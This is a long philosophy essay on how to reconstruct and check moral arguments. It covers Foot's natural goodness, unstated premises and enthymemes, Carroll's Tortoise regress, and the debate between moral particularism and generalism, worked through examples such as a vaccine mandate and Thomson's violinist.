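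"Human beings keep their promises" looks like the sentence about wolves, but philosophers dispute it differently. Callicles, a character in Plato's *Gorgias*, holds that justice is only a convention and that taking it seriously is a vice. On Thompson's reading, he regards the just man as a sort of human bonsai, stunted by his upbringing. Thompson points out that Callicles can accept the whole method of judging people as members of their kind. Callicles disagrees with Foot about what a sound human being is like, and counting broken promises would not settle that disagreement.

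In an appendix written after Foot's book appeared, Thompson separates three claims that help to locate this disagreement. The first is that there could be a species whose members reason well only if they consider more than how to get what they want. The second is that human beings are such a species. The third is that human beings who reason well act on considerations that include justice, benevolence and prudence. Callicles can grant the first two and reject the third. Thompson allows that Callicles might have been right about intelligent Martians, whose lives might have no place for justice.

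Singer's test seems to classify "Wolves hunt in packs" as descriptive, since no change of norms would make it false. The human premise is different if it is really a claim about how a person with sound practical reason behaves, because Callicles and Foot can agree on every observable fact and still disagree about it. Thompson might reject this classification, since on his view the premise could be a plain fact about one species, which its members happen to know by reasoning about what to do. Perhaps the division between descriptive and normative statements does miss such premises. But it still makes sense to treat them as normative when examining an argument, since an opponent can challenge them only by giving reasons about how people should live.

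### Why should the wolf care?

Even if Jones agrees that breaking promises is a defect in a human being, whether he ought to pay Smith is a separate question. Geach raised this problem in 1956 when he asked why calling adultery a "bad human act" should deter a man who intends to commit it. Telling the man that it is his duty to avoid bad acts would either repeat the description or add an unexplained command. Geach thought the only relevant answer to "Why shouldn't I?" was an appeal to something the man wants.

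Geach believed he could always find such a want. Calling a knife good guides only people who are choosing a knife, but everyone has to choose how to act. He inferred that calling a way of acting good or bad must matter to everyone. This does not quite follow. The adulterer has to choose how to act, and presumably wants to choose well by his own standards, but he may not want to choose as a good specimen of humanity would.

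John McDowell illustrates the difficulty in *Two Sorts of Naturalism* (1995) with an imagined wolf that acquires reason. The wolf can now step back from its inclination to hunt with the others and ask why it should take part. If we tell it that wolves need to cooperate, it can agree and still wonder whether to let the others do the hunting. McDowell thinks that people with a good upbringing do see reasons to be just, but he objects to the idea that facts about a species could supply those reasons from outside.

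In the 1970s Foot argued that a person who did not care about morality might have no reason to obey it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) notes that she later revised her position on whether moral judgements necessarily give people reasons. In *Natural Goodness* she treats practical reason as a human capacity that, like eyesight, can be sound or defective. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Philippa Foot* illustrates her view with someone so committed to fashion that he puts it before more basic needs. Foot denies that the strength of his commitment makes this rational, because a reasonable person has to recognise that what protects and sustains human life matters more than what is merely pleasant.

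On Thompson's account, the reasons we have are the ones we take into account when we reason well. If human beings reason well only when they treat a promise as a reason, Jones already has that reason and does not need to look for one after learning that he is defective. His failure to see it is part of what is wrong with him.

Thompson's theory also casts doubt on the story of the wolf. He thinks a power such as conceptual thought cannot appear in one individual whose species lacks it, any more than someone who has never learned arithmetic can do long division. So a reasoning wolf would have to belong to a reasoning kind. We would then have no idea what counted as a good reason for it, and we could not find out by looking at the habits of ordinary wolves.

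This makes Foot's position consistent, but it will not persuade anyone who doubts it. Jones can ask why he should reason in the way Foot considers sound for human beings, and Foot can only offer further reasons of the kind he rejects. Thompson accepts this. He says that confidence in such fundamental reasons must at some level be groundless, and he thinks Foot and McDowell agree. The step from defect to "ought" therefore convinces people who already take promises seriously, as nearly everyone does. Black's argument about Fischer's queen was similarly limited because it depended on Fischer's wish to win, but Foot denies that Jones's reason depends on anything he happens to want.

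### Checking an argument about human nature

Suppose a newspaper columnist writes that people can live well together only if they can trust one another's word, that the mayor has broken his promise of a referendum, and that he ought to hold one. If a checker fails the column because it states no normative premise, she assumes that its first claim is merely descriptive and that such facts about human life give the mayor no reason to act. Foot denies at least the second assumption, so the checker has taken a side in the dispute. She would take the opposite side if she passed the column as complete, because McDowell's wolf would ask for more than such facts as a reason to act.

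She can avoid both by writing out the premises the columnist seems to rely on. The first is that someone who breaks promises fails to live well as a human being. The second is that the mayor has reason to live well in that sense. A neo-Aristotelian may think these premises only spell out what the column already said, but he can accept them, and the mayor's supporters can now say which one they reject. Godwin, who thought that promises create no obligations, would reject the first, as would a follower of Callicles. The wolf would accept the first but dispute the second.

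The checker should be less patient with a columnist who defends the mayor by saying that politicians have always broken their promises. That is a claim about what usually happens, and Thompson's theory does not support the defense. The theory also doesn't justify condemning a practice just by calling it "unnatural". Thompson mentions the fear that neo-Aristotelians will try to prove usury and contraception wrong in this way, and he regards it as a misunderstanding. They would first have to show that doing without these things is part of a good human life, and their opponents could dispute that premise like any other moral claim.

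## Finding the unstated premise: reconstruction and its limits

To assess the column about the mayor's referendum, the checker had to write out two premises the columnist had left unstated. Critics of moral arguments often have to do this, and two careful critics may supply different premises for the same argument, because many different premises could fill the logical gap.

Logicians call an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion an enthymeme. Aristotle noticed that public speakers leave out what their listeners can supply. To show that Doreius has won a contest with a crown as its prize, a speaker need only say that he won at the Olympics, because everyone knows that Olympic winners receive crowns. Most everyday arguments also leave premises unstated. Hitchcock, in *The Problem of Missing Premisses*, reports on samples of arguments from scholarly books and calls to radio talk shows.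 In each sample, the conclusion followed logically from the stated premises in fewer than one argument in ten.

### Four premises for one argument

Reconstruction starts with the conclusion, which the author may not have stated. An advertiser who claims that bigger burgers are better and that Burger King's burgers are bigger can leave readers to conclude that Burger King's are better. In *The Problem of Missing Premises*, the philosopher Trudy Govier considers it fairly safe to supply a conclusion of this kind, because people are committed to whatever their statements entail. Supplying a premise is riskier, because people are not committed to every claim that would entail something they believe.

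The critic then lists the stated premises and asks what is missing between them and the conclusion. Robert Ennis, in a 1982 article on implicit assumptions, distinguished this missing link from other things an author takes for granted. The speaker in the vaccine argument presumably has studies to back up his figure of 400 deaths, and he presupposes that a vaccine exists. Neither assumption gets him from the figure to the duty. For that he needs a premise containing "ought", or one that does the same work, as the premise that Aunt Dahlia is always right did. There are at least four candidates:

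- The bare conditional: if this mandate would prevent 400 deaths a year, the city ought to adopt it.
- The small-cost premise: anyone who can prevent many deaths at small cost ought to do so.
- The welfare premise: everyone ought to do whatever would produce the most welfare.
- The city-duty premise: a city government ought to use its legal powers to prevent deaths among its residents.

Only the bare conditional completes the argument by itself. With the small-cost premise, the speaker must add that the mandate would cost little. With the welfare premise, he must add that no alternative would produce more welfare. With the city-duty premise, he must add that the mandate is within the city's powers and that the people it would save are residents.

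The four premises also commit him to different verdicts about other cases:

| Premise | A large employer could prevent many deaths with a similar rule, at small cost | A ruinously expensive ban on cars would prevent 400 residents' deaths a year | A gift the size of the mandate's budget would save 4,000 lives a year abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare conditional | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |
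| Small cost | The employer ought to impose the rule | No verdict | The city ought to make the gift, if the sum is small |
| Welfare | The employer ought to impose the rule, if nothing else would do more good | The city ought to ban cars only if nothing else would do more good | The city ought to make the gift, if nothing else would do more good |
| City duty | No verdict | The city ought to ban cars, if it has the power | No verdict |

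A speaker who thinks cities should leave foreign aid to national governments will not accept the welfare premise. That premise may not even support his conclusion, since he has not compared the mandate with alternatives such as free voluntary vaccination. The city-duty premise does not require foreign aid, but it sets no limit on cost, so it commits him to the car ban.

The small-cost premise looks the most reasonable, but it depends on the mandate costing little, which sounds like a factual claim about spending. The resident who opposes the mandate would say that compelling people to undergo a medical procedure is itself a large cost, whatever the city spends. The speaker has therefore moved their moral disagreement into a premise that a checker might easily classify as descriptive.

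### Choosing between them

A critic choosing among these premises will want to be faithful to the author, attributing to him only what he believes or would accept. She will also want a plausible premise, and she should be charitable, giving him the best argument his words allow. These aims can conflict. If the author is a utilitarian, who thinks the right act is always the one that produces the most welfare, the welfare premise is the faithful choice, but the small-cost premise would probably make a better argument.

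Ennis separated the assumptions a speaker used from those needed to make the argument a good one. Burke (1985) explains in *Unstated Premises* that, for Ennis, a claim about which assumptions a speaker used is a hypothesis to explain why he argued as he did. The speaker's other opinions are evidence for or against it, and the critic can ask him if he is available. Neither his opinions nor his answer can settle what the argument needs, because he may have relied on much more than it needs, or on too little.

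Hitchcock (1985), in *Enthymematic Arguments*, gives this example: "All socialists support trade unions, so you are a socialist." The person arguing probably assumes that you support trade unions, but the conclusion still doesn't follow, since people who are not socialists may support them too. A critic should attribute this assumption to him if the aim is to reconstruct his thinking, but making the conclusion follow requires a stronger premise.

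Govier shows how a critic can be unfair to an argument by supplying too sweeping a premise. In 1970 the ecologist Garrett Hardin suggested controlling population by sterilising women after a certain number of children. For readers who found this shocking, he proposed starting with twenty children, which he thought would not shock them, and then lowering the number until it was small enough to work. One could complete his argument with the premise that whatever is permissible in an extreme case is also permissible in a less extreme but socially important one. This premise is easy to refute, since an army may seize private cars during an invasion but a city may not seize them to relieve a shortage of buses. But Hardin may never have believed it, so refuting it does not necessarily refute him. Govier thinks his argument is bad as it stands.

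Too much charity causes a different problem. If the resident replaces the speaker's welfare premise with one she finds more sensible, she may end up assessing her own argument. Govier does not object to this when the aim is to find out whether the conclusion is true, although it is then unclear why the resident should pay any attention to what the speaker said. If her aim is to find out whether he has good reasons, she has to allow that he may reason in ways she finds odd or wrong.

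### The premise that always works

The bare conditional creates a serious problem for the completeness check, because it can make any argument valid. Suppose someone argues that the city's flag is blue, so the city ought to adopt the mandate. He can make the argument valid by adding the premise "If the city's flag is blue, the city ought to adopt the mandate". We learn only that he thinks the conclusion follows, which we already knew. Adding the conclusion itself as a premise would have the same result.

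A critic also cannot avoid the bare conditional by asking for the most plausible premise, as Ennis recommended. Let P be the stated premises, C the conclusion and Q any premise that completes the argument. If P and Q together entail C, then Q alone entails "if P, then C". The bare conditional is therefore true whenever Q is, so it is at least as likely to be true as Q. Burke uses this point to argue that Ennis's criteria never justify preferring a more informative premise. A stronger premise may seem more plausible than the conditional at first, but only until we notice that it entails the conditional.

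In an earlier textbook, Hitchcock tried to exclude the bare conditional by requiring that unstated premises be testable. Burke replied that we can test the conditional just as well as the original inference. Someone who doubts that 400 deaths justify a mandate has the same reasons for doubting the conditional.

By 1985 Hitchcock had a better answer. He considers the argument that Depo-Provera, a contraceptive drug, is safe because it is an effective contraceptive. Suppose the drug is safe. Then, on the usual logical reading of "if", the conditional "If Depo-Provera is an effective contraceptive, then it is safe" is true simply because its second part is true. Adding this conditional as a premise makes the argument valid, and all its premises are true, but it is still obviously a bad argument. We would naturally object that the Dalkon Shield, another contraceptive, was effective but unsafe.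 This objection is relevant only if the person arguing is committed to a claim about contraceptives other than Depo-Provera. Hitchcock concludes that anyone who gives an enthymeme implicitly accepts a generalisation of its bare conditional.

It is often unclear how far to generalise an unstated premise. Hitchcock discusses the argument that marijuana should be legal because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, which is legal. If this commits the speaker to legalising anything no more dangerous than something legal, a critic can reply that driving without a seat belt is no more dangerous than hang-gliding. Hitchcock finds this reply unfair, because the speaker was comparing drugs. He lets context and plausibility limit the generalisation, so a critic still has to use judgement.

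Burke's objection to another theorist's preference for general premises also applies here. Suppose the speaker seems to rely on the claim that a city ought to adopt any measure that would prevent 400 deaths a year, and the resident refutes it with the example of a walking-pace speed limit. He can retreat to the narrower claim that if the mandate would prevent 400 deaths a year, the city ought to adopt it. Burke thinks it is then fair to say that the speaker relies on a claim he has given no reason to accept, rather than a false one. That seems right, but the resident has still made progress, because she can now ask what makes the mandate different from the speed limit. Whether his answer has to be a general principle is a further question.

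Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, limit trivial additions in another way. They require a reconstruction both to entail the conclusion and to fit a familiar pattern of reasoning from a catalogue compiled by the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton. In one of their examples, the writer of a tweet tells a politician that he should go to jail for mandating a "useless vaccine" and taking away people's rights. The relevant pattern is that an action is wrong, someone did it, and so that person deserves condemnation. The writer has left out the premise that imposing the mandate was morally wrong. This method would exclude the argument about the flag, which fits no sensible pattern. It would help less in choosing between the small-cost premise and the city-duty premise, because people commonly argue both from good consequences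 and from the duties of an office.

Govier rules out the bare conditional because it is neither easier nor harder to assess than the original argument. Burke goes further and recommends that a critic supply an informative premise only if she accepts it herself, and otherwise criticise the inference directly. On this advice, the resident does not need to guess which of the four premises the speaker had in mind. She can say that preventing deaths does not always justify compulsion, and ask him why it does here.

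### Must every good argument be valid?

Much of this difficulty comes from deductivism, the view that all good arguments are valid. Govier's main example is Stephen Thomas's textbook *Practical Reasoning in Natural Language*, which teaches students to add premises until an argument becomes valid. Any doubt about the inference then becomes doubt about a premise. Govier objects that all arguments reconstructed this way are equally good logically, and only the truth of their premises distinguishes them. Fallacies, analogies and ordinary inductive arguments all become valid arguments with a doubtful premise, so they disappear as separate categories.

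Deductivism also makes it hard to show that an argument has failed. Thomas holds that an argument is unsound only if every set of premises that would make it valid includes a falsehood. There are endlessly many such sets, so in practice he advises students to consider every reasonable one. The resident would have to refute the small-cost premise, the welfare premise, the city-duty premise and any other reasonable premise that would make the argument valid.

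Even simple arguments become unwieldy when we add the premises needed to make them valid. Govier takes a short passage by Stephen Toulmin and June Goodfield about Voltaire, who tried to weigh fire. They say that common sense could not have told him the attempt was useless, because the chemist Lavoisier later helped to create our common-sense ideas about matter. They conclude that we should be suspicious of how obvious it now seems that fire is not a substance. Govier tries to make this argument valid without using a bare conditional or a generalisation of one. She adds five premises, including one about when two sets of common-sense beliefs are identical, and still doubts that they are enough. She thinks deductivism appeals to people partly because a reconstructed argument is so clear that they forget to ask whether it accurately represents the original.

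### Warrants and the Tortoise

Several philosophers deny that the missing link is a premise. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), Toulmin separated the grounds of an argument from its warrant, which licenses the step from the grounds to the conclusion. In the vaccine argument, the forecast of 400 deaths prevented is the ground, and the warrant might be that cities ought to adopt cheap measures that save many lives. Someone who doubts the ground will ask for the studies, while a person questioning the warrant will ask what the studies have to do with the city's duty. The speaker could answer the second question with what Toulmin called backing, perhaps by explaining what city governments are for.

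The classic argument for keeping such licences separate from premises comes from Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). Achilles presents the Tortoise with a short proof:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: So the two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not yet Z. Achilles answers that Z must be true if A and B are. The Tortoise agrees, but asks him to write this down as a further premise, C: "If A and B are true, Z must be true."

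The Tortoise now accepts A, B and C, but still not Z. Achilles tells him that anyone who grants all three must grant Z. The Tortoise treats this as another premise and has Achilles write it down as D: "If A and B and C are true, Z must be true." He accepts D too, but says he need not grant Z until he has granted a still longer premise, E. When *What the Tortoise said to Achilles* ends, months later, Achilles has nearly filled his notebook, and the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and expects several million more.

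However many premises a person adds, she must still draw the conclusion from them, and to do so she relies on a rule that is not one of her premises. Govier extends this point beyond formal logic, quoting Judith Thomson, one of Searle's critics, on the inference from "this is red" to "this is coloured". Anyone who reasons this way must believe that whatever is red is coloured, but Thomson denies that this makes the belief a suppressed premise. Similarly, Grennan (1994), in *Are "Gap-Fillers" Missing Premisses?*, argues that in "Elvis is a man, so Elvis is mortal", the unstated generalisation that all men are mortal supports the claim that the conclusion follows, and so is not a missing premise.

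Carroll's regress shows that we must stop adding premises somewhere, but we can still state the moral premise before we stop. Suppose the resident accepts that the mandate would prevent many deaths and cost little. Until the speaker states the small-cost premise, she can accept everything he has said and still reject his conclusion because she disagrees with him about morality, so asking him for that premise does not start a regress. If she accepts that premise too and still rejects the conclusion, she is behaving like the Tortoise, and another premise will not help.

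### Inferences that rely on content

Wilfrid Sellars argued in 1953 that some good inferences, called material inferences, depend on their subject matter and not only on their form. An example is "It is raining, so the streets will be wet." Sellars held that the rules behind these inferences help determine what descriptive words mean, so someone who never inferred anything about wetness from "rain" would hardly understand the word. His student Robert Brandom developed this into a general theory of meaning and applied it to decisions. On his view, a person can reason well by going straight from "Repeating this gossip would do pointless harm" to deciding not to repeat it. When she says that people ought not to do pointless harm, she makes explicit that she endorses such inferences.

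Hitchcock now thinks that most enthymemes have no missing premise. His evidence is partly introspective. He once reasoned that a house would be easy to find because it was just off the main road, and he was not aware of omitting anything. Since he was reasoning to himself, he could not have been leaving out something his audience already knew, as Aristotle's speakers did. This is good evidence that people need not have a further premise in mind, but weaker evidence about what their reasoning depends on, since people also follow rules of grammar without being aware of them.

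Hitchcock still scrutinises the missing link. He holds that a conclusion follows only if the argument falls under an acceptable generalisation, which must hold in hypothetical cases as well as actual ones. To assess his reasoning about the house, we would ask whether houses just off main roads are generally easy to find, and we would ask much the same question if we treated that generalisation as an unstated premise. Magnus and Mandle make a similar point about the person who warns Nate about the pit.

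The choice between warrant and premise affects what a checker may conclude. If Toulmin, Sellars and Brandom are right, the vaccine argument could be good even though it states no normative premise and is not formally valid. So a checker who finds no such premise should ask the speaker what justifies his inference, rather than tell him he has made a logical mistake.

### Who needs valid moral arguments?

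Mark Nelson, who devised the argument about Aunt Dahlia, later suggested in *Who Needs Valid Moral Arguments?* (2003) that philosophers cared so much about deriving moral conclusions from facts because they were worried about a sceptical argument. One of its premises is that all moral knowledge must either be non-inferential or rest on valid or inductively strong arguments from factual premises. Anyone who accepts this premise and doubts that people know moral truths without inference will badly want a valid argument from "is" to "ought". Nelson rejects the premise, so he does not think that moral knowledge depends on finding such an argument.

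*Ethical Naturalism reredux*, a Crooked Timber blog post, similarly argues that someone with moral concepts can come to know moral facts from facts about human beings, comparing this to working out who won a match from the final scores. The comparison is helpful, but scores determine a winner only under the rules of a particular game. If Ann scored 70 and Ben scored 75, Ben won if they were playing darts for points, but Ann won if they were playing golf. People who know the game don't need its rule stated, but the speaker and the resident are more like two spectators who disagree about which game they are watching.

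Even if Nelson is right about knowledge, the speaker may still need to state his moral premise to persuade the resident. Deductivists rightly point out that once he has stated a premise that makes his argument valid, she can no longer accept all his premises and reject his conclusion, so she has to look for a premise to reject. Michael Scriven, whom Burke also discusses, observed that when a critic patches up an argument by adding an assumption, that assumption "will now come under fire". A critic can value this scrutiny without believing that every good argument is valid, provided the added premise is more informative than the bare conditional.

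### When leaving it out is a fault

Omitting a premise is harmless when everyone accepts it, as people normally accept that someone about to walk into a pit should stop. Pastor and Oostdijk link such omissions to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that speakers should give no more information than a conversation requires. They add that the same habit lets people slip in claims that listeners would otherwise question.

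A 2020 analysis by Lombardi Vallauri and colleagues examined Italian campaign slogans from 2006. Contentious claims, such as that the Left would introduce property taxes, went largely unchallenged when the slogans only implied them. When pilot versions stated the same claims openly, people resisted at once and found them implausible. The linguist Anne Reboul suggests this may be because people who work out an unstated claim for themselves tend to regard it as their own and believe it more readily. The claim about property taxes is a prediction rather than a moral principle, so it is only indirect evidence about missing normative premises. But a listener who supplies the premise "saving lives justifies compulsion" without noticing could be misled in the same way.

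The same vaccine argument, word for word, may therefore be faultless at a meeting of health officials who all accept compulsory vaccination but faulty at a public hearing. Even at the meeting, the officials' agreement may not be enough if they are deciding for the whole city, because the decision also affects residents who object to compulsion.

The speaker at the public hearing needs to state the premise the resident would dispute, which is that a city may compel people to undergo a medical procedure when doing so would save enough lives. Adding only that preventable deaths are bad would not correct the omission.

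## Must the missing premise be a general principle?

When the resident asks why 400 deaths a year justify a vaccine mandate but not a walking-pace speed limit, the speaker can state a principle, perhaps that a city ought to adopt any life-saving measure that does not greatly disrupt ordinary life. Or he can just point out that the speed limit would take hours out of everyone's day. Generalists hold that moral thinking depends on principles, so they will look for one behind this remark, while particularists hold that the remark may be enough by itself.

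### The case for generality

R. M. Hare argued in *Freedom and Reason* (1963) that moral judgements are universalizable, meaning that anyone who judges that a person ought to do something must accept that anybody in a relevantly similar situation ought to do the same. In Hare's example, with names added, Ben has lent money to Ann and borrowed money from Carl, and the law lets creditors send debtors to prison. If Ben says he ought to send Ann to prison, he has to accept that Carl ought to send him there too, unless he can find a relevant difference between the two debts, and the fact that he is the debtor in one of them doesn't count.

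People often try to be consistent by applying the same principle to similar cases. Jonathan Dancy describes this view of consistency in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* before arguing against it. Someone who applies "don't lie" to her friends but not to strangers is inconsistent. She can become consistent by changing her principle to "don't lie to your friends", but a critic can then object that this principle is not impartial.

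Another argument for principles starts from the fact that wrong acts are wrong because of their other features. If people can reliably tell from those features which acts are wrong, they seem to know, at least implicitly, some regularities that connect the features with wrongness, and moral principles state such regularities.

A verdict that cites no principle is also hard to criticise. If the mayor says only that he may break this promise, his critics have no claim about other promises to test. He can also always find some difference between his promise and everyone else's. Philosophers call this special pleading, and people who do it usually think they are being impartial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) describes a generalist remedy, which is to adopt a principle publicly before one's own interests are at stake, so that any later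 exception looks like a lapse. Dancy's remedy is to look hard at the reasons in the case again. He admits that this is fallible but says that principles are too. He seems too optimistic, since a mayor who wants to avoid a referendum will probably find the same excuse the second time he looks.

### Treating like cases alike

Universalizability does not require anyone to have a usable principle. The speaker could satisfy it by saying that any city exactly like this one ought to adopt the same mandate. Given supervenience, he is committed to that anyway. But no other city is exactly like this one, and his statement does not pick out the facts that matter. Both sides generally agree that such statements are not moral principles, because they are full of irrelevant detail and explain nothing. Hare distinguished universality from generality and allowed that a universal principle could be very specific.

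People can even argue from consistency without agreeing on a principle for the cases they compare. *A Defence of Non-deductive Reconstructions of Analogical Arguments* (Guarini, 2004) discusses the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's analysis of a lawsuit in which a group of black women complained that General Motors had not hired enough black women. The company had hired white women and black men, and the court dismissed the case because the law listed race and sex as separate grounds but did not mention combinations. Crenshaw pointed out that courts had not dismissed white men's claims of reverse discrimination on this ground, although those claims also combined race and sex. She concluded that courts should treat the two kinds of claim alike. People can accept her argument whether they think courts should hear all combined claims or none.

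Dancy disagrees with Hare about a stronger idea, which Dancy calls atomism. This is the view that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case counts in favour of any act that has it. Whether Hare believed this is open to dispute. Universalizability does not imply it, because two cases can share a feature but differ in other ways that change how the feature counts.

### Reasons that change sides

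Particularism is a family of views, as Väyrynen notes. The best known is Dancy's, which rests on holism about reasons, the claim that a feature can count in favour of something in one case, against it in another, and not at all in a third. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the red appearance is a reason to believe that the thing is blue, and not even a weak reason to believe that it is red.

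Dancy thinks reasons for action work the same way. An act's illegality usually counts against it, but may count in its favour for someone protesting against a law that interferes with private life. Wiping the sweat from a torturer's brow while he works is considerate, but Dancy thinks that doesn't make the act any better. Dancy even finds an exception for promises, by imagining someone who has promised not to keep her next three promises.

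Particularists describe such cases by assigning facts different roles. A favourer is a fact that counts in favour of an act, as Jones's promise counts in favour of paying Smith. An enabler is a fact that allows a favourer to count. If Smith had extracted the promise at gunpoint, it might give Jones no reason to pay, so the fact that Jones promised freely is an enabler rather than a further reason to pay Smith. An intensifier makes a favourer count for more. For example, the fact that a remark is funny is a reason to make it, and an overly sombre mood makes that reason stronger. A defeater cancels a favourer, as when the remark is so offensive that its being funny no longer counts in its favour.

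Dancy argues from holism that morality can do without principles. An absolute principle states that all acts of some kind are wrong overall, while a contributory principle states only that some feature always counts against an act, whatever else counts in its favour. If holism is true, we have no general assurance that any feature always counts the same way. Yet people recognise what matters in particular cases, so Dancy infers that this ability does not depend on such principles. He allows that a few features might count the same way in every case.

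He compares moral experience to knowing the word "and". Competent speakers understand "two and two make four", "the smoke rose higher and higher" and "And what do you think you are doing?" without tracing these uses to one core meaning. Similarly, a person who understands cruelty knows many kinds of difference it can make and can recognise new ones.

### Principles with room for exceptions

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge reply that holism is compatible with principles, because a principle can mention the enablers and defeaters. "A promise is a reason to do what one promised, unless someone extracted it by force or the promised act is immoral" is a general principle, even though it implies that some promises give no reason. They think Kant held a view of this kind about happiness. On that view, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour if the act is consistent with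 the moral law, but not otherwise. In *Principled Ethics* (2006) they defend "generalism as a regulative ideal".

Dancy answers that the list of exceptions has no obvious end. He adds that even if someone completed it, the long statement would not be Jones's reason for paying, which is just that he promised. It would only guarantee that his promise was a reason. The first point is a good objection to anyone who claims to have finished the list. The second matters less to someone checking an argument. The absence of force may not be a reason for Jones to pay Smith, but if someone did force him to promise, the argument that he ought to pay may well fail.

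Dancy also says that if holism is true, any principles that held would be "cosmic accidents". That depends on what goodness is. If being good is the same thing as being a pleasure free of malice, then it is no accident that pleasure counts only when it is not malicious. Holism therefore refutes many simple principles but leaves open whether there are complicated ones. McKeever and Ridge argue that there must be, since a wise person can judge reliably in new situations only if a finite number of features matter in regular ways. Their critics doubt that anyone is that wise, and point out that people often know things in other fields without having principles.

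Other generalists weaken the principles. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross listed prima facie duties, such as keeping promises and not causing harm. He thought that each always counts, but that no exceptionless principle settles what to do when they conflict. Mark Lance and Margaret Little allow more exceptions than Ross. On their view, lying is wrong in normal or privileged conditions, and a game whose players agree to deceive one another falls outside those conditions. They compare such principles to "tigers have stripes", which an unstriped tiger doesn't refute, just as a wolf that hunts alone doesn't refute Thompson's statement about wolves. Väyrynen also thinks that a proper account of hedged principles can explain what good moral judges know. Cullity's *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons* describes an intermediate position, weak particularism, on which some features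 vary in how they count and others do not.

A hedged principle is easier to believe but proves less. "Lying is wrong in normal conditions" and "this is a lie" do not entail that this lie is wrong. The speaker must add that conditions here are normal, which is a judgement about the particular case. Ross's principles have a similar limit. Even given a duty to keep promises, someone still has to judge that nothing in this case outweighs it.

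Brad Hooker defends principles because they make people predictable, which helps them cooperate. Dancy replies that people can judge case by case and still behave predictably. Much research in other fields has found that rules outperform expert judgement, which gives Hooker's side some support. But generalists who hedge their principles would have to show that hedged principles combined with judgement make people more predictable than judgement alone. Even if Hooker is right that people should live by rules, an argument about a single act could still be sound without citing one.

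### Two versions of the violinist

Philosophers often defend a moral conclusion by comparing cases. In *A Defense of Abortion* (1971), Judith Thomson granted for the sake of argument that a foetus is a person with a right to life. She then asked readers to imagine that the Society of Music Lovers has kidnapped them and plugged a famous violinist into their kidneys. He will die if they unplug themselves now, but he will have recovered in nine months. Many people think that unplugging is permissible, and Thomson used this verdict to argue that abortion can be permissible even if the foetus is a person.

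Waller, in *Classifying and Analyzing Analogies*, thinks such arguments depend on a general principle. Applied to pregnancy after rape, his version runs roughly as follows:

1. You may unplug yourself from the violinist.
2. The most plausible reason is that nobody has to sustain a life if she has done nothing to take on that obligation.
3. A woman who is pregnant because of rape has done nothing to take on an obligation to sustain the foetus.
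4. So she may end the pregnancy.

Govier (1989), in *Analogies and Missing Premises*, denies that the principle is a premise. On her pattern, the speaker goes directly from one case to the other:

1. The violinist is a person who needs your body for nine months, and other people made him depend on you by force.
2. After a rape, the foetus is (we are assuming) a person who needs the woman's body for nine months, and someone else made it depend on her by force.
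3. You may unplug yourself from the violinist.
4. So the woman may end the pregnancy.

In Waller's version, the conclusion follows from the principle, so once we accept the principle we no longer need the violinist, except perhaps as evidence for it. The philosopher Renford Bambrough, whom Govier quotes in *Two Unreceived Views about Reasoning and Argument*, objected more generally to resting a verdict on a rule that already covers the disputed case, saying that such a rule "simply awards itself the prize".

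The principle is also easier to refute than the verdict about the violinist. If you pass a toddler drowning in a shallow pond, you have done nothing to take on an obligation to save her, but nearly everyone thinks you must pull her out. This refutes the principle as worded but does little to weaken Thomson's comparison, because wading into a pond is very different from spending nine months attached to a stranger. Govier's warning about Hardin's argument also applies to analogies.

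Several principles are available. Pomona College's *Thomson on Abortion* (2023) draws the lesson that a right to life does not give anyone a right to use another person's body. Boonin (1997) describes Thomson as treating pregnancy as Good Samaritanism, in which a woman makes a considerable sacrifice to offer the foetus something it needs but has no right to. Neither idea mentions force, so both seem to cover many pregnancies that did not result from rape. Waller's principle might not cover them, since a critic could say that a woman who chose to have sex took on some responsibility.

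Guarini adds some evidence from his classroom. Before teaching the violinist case, he presents students with several principles, including one that a person need not sustain a life that others have made dependent on her by force. Some students reject the principles and oppose abortion after rape, then change their minds about abortion when they consider the violinist. Of these students, some also come to accept a principle, but the rest still endorse none. This is a teacher's report, not a controlled study, but it counts somewhat against Waller's claim that an analogy reminds people of a principle they already share. Guarini also objects that analogies vary in strength with how alike the cases are, whereas in Waller's version the principle either entails the conclusion or does not.

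Govier's version loses formal validity, and it is unclear which similarities matter. Suppose a critic says that the comparison fails because a mother and her foetus are biologically related. Waller thinks that unless the two sides ask why you may unplug yourself from the violinist, they will repeat their intuitions more and more vehemently. Govier would have them consider whether you could still unplug yourself if the violinist turned out to be your long-lost son. Readers who think you could still do so have some reason to dismiss the point about biology. But a critic who accepts holism can reply that kinship might matter in pregnancy without mattering in the hospital. Particularism therefore makes it harder to settle disputes by comparing cases.

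Govier agrees with Waller that if certain features make it permissible to unplug the violinist, then some universal claim about those features must be true, and that anyone who uses the analogy is committed to there being such a claim. She denies only that this claim is a premise, since the speaker often cannot say what it is. Freeman (2013), in *Govier's A Priori Analogy and Ground Adequacy*, would add the qualification "other things being equal" to her pattern, which would bring it closer to the hedged principles.

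### Which tests a particularist can pass

Suppose a manager plans to read out an employee's mistakes at a staff meeting, and a colleague objects:

> It would humiliate her. That counts against it here, and nothing here outweighs that. So you ought not to do it.

The colleague passes the presence check because "That it would humiliate her counts against it here" is a normative premise, even though it concerns one employee and one meeting. By Singer's test, a change of norms could make the premise false while the employee felt just as humiliated.

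If she had said only "It would humiliate her, so you ought not to do it", a checker who treats "humiliate" as descriptive would fail her argument. Dancy would think this unfair. He reads "that is stealing, and therefore it is wrong" as saying that the act is wrong because it is stealing, not as an inference with an unstated principle. But on his reading the speaker has already made a normative claim about what the reason is, so she could easily state it separately.

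To pass the completeness check, the colleague has to connect the balance of reasons with what the manager ought to do. She can add "If nothing here outweighs the humiliation, you ought not to do it", which applies only to this meeting. Selim Berker argued in 2007 that particularists cannot explain what "counts against" means, because they deny that any finite rule determines how reasons combine into a verdict. If he is right, the colleague's premise is obscure, but the checker can still see that the argument is complete.

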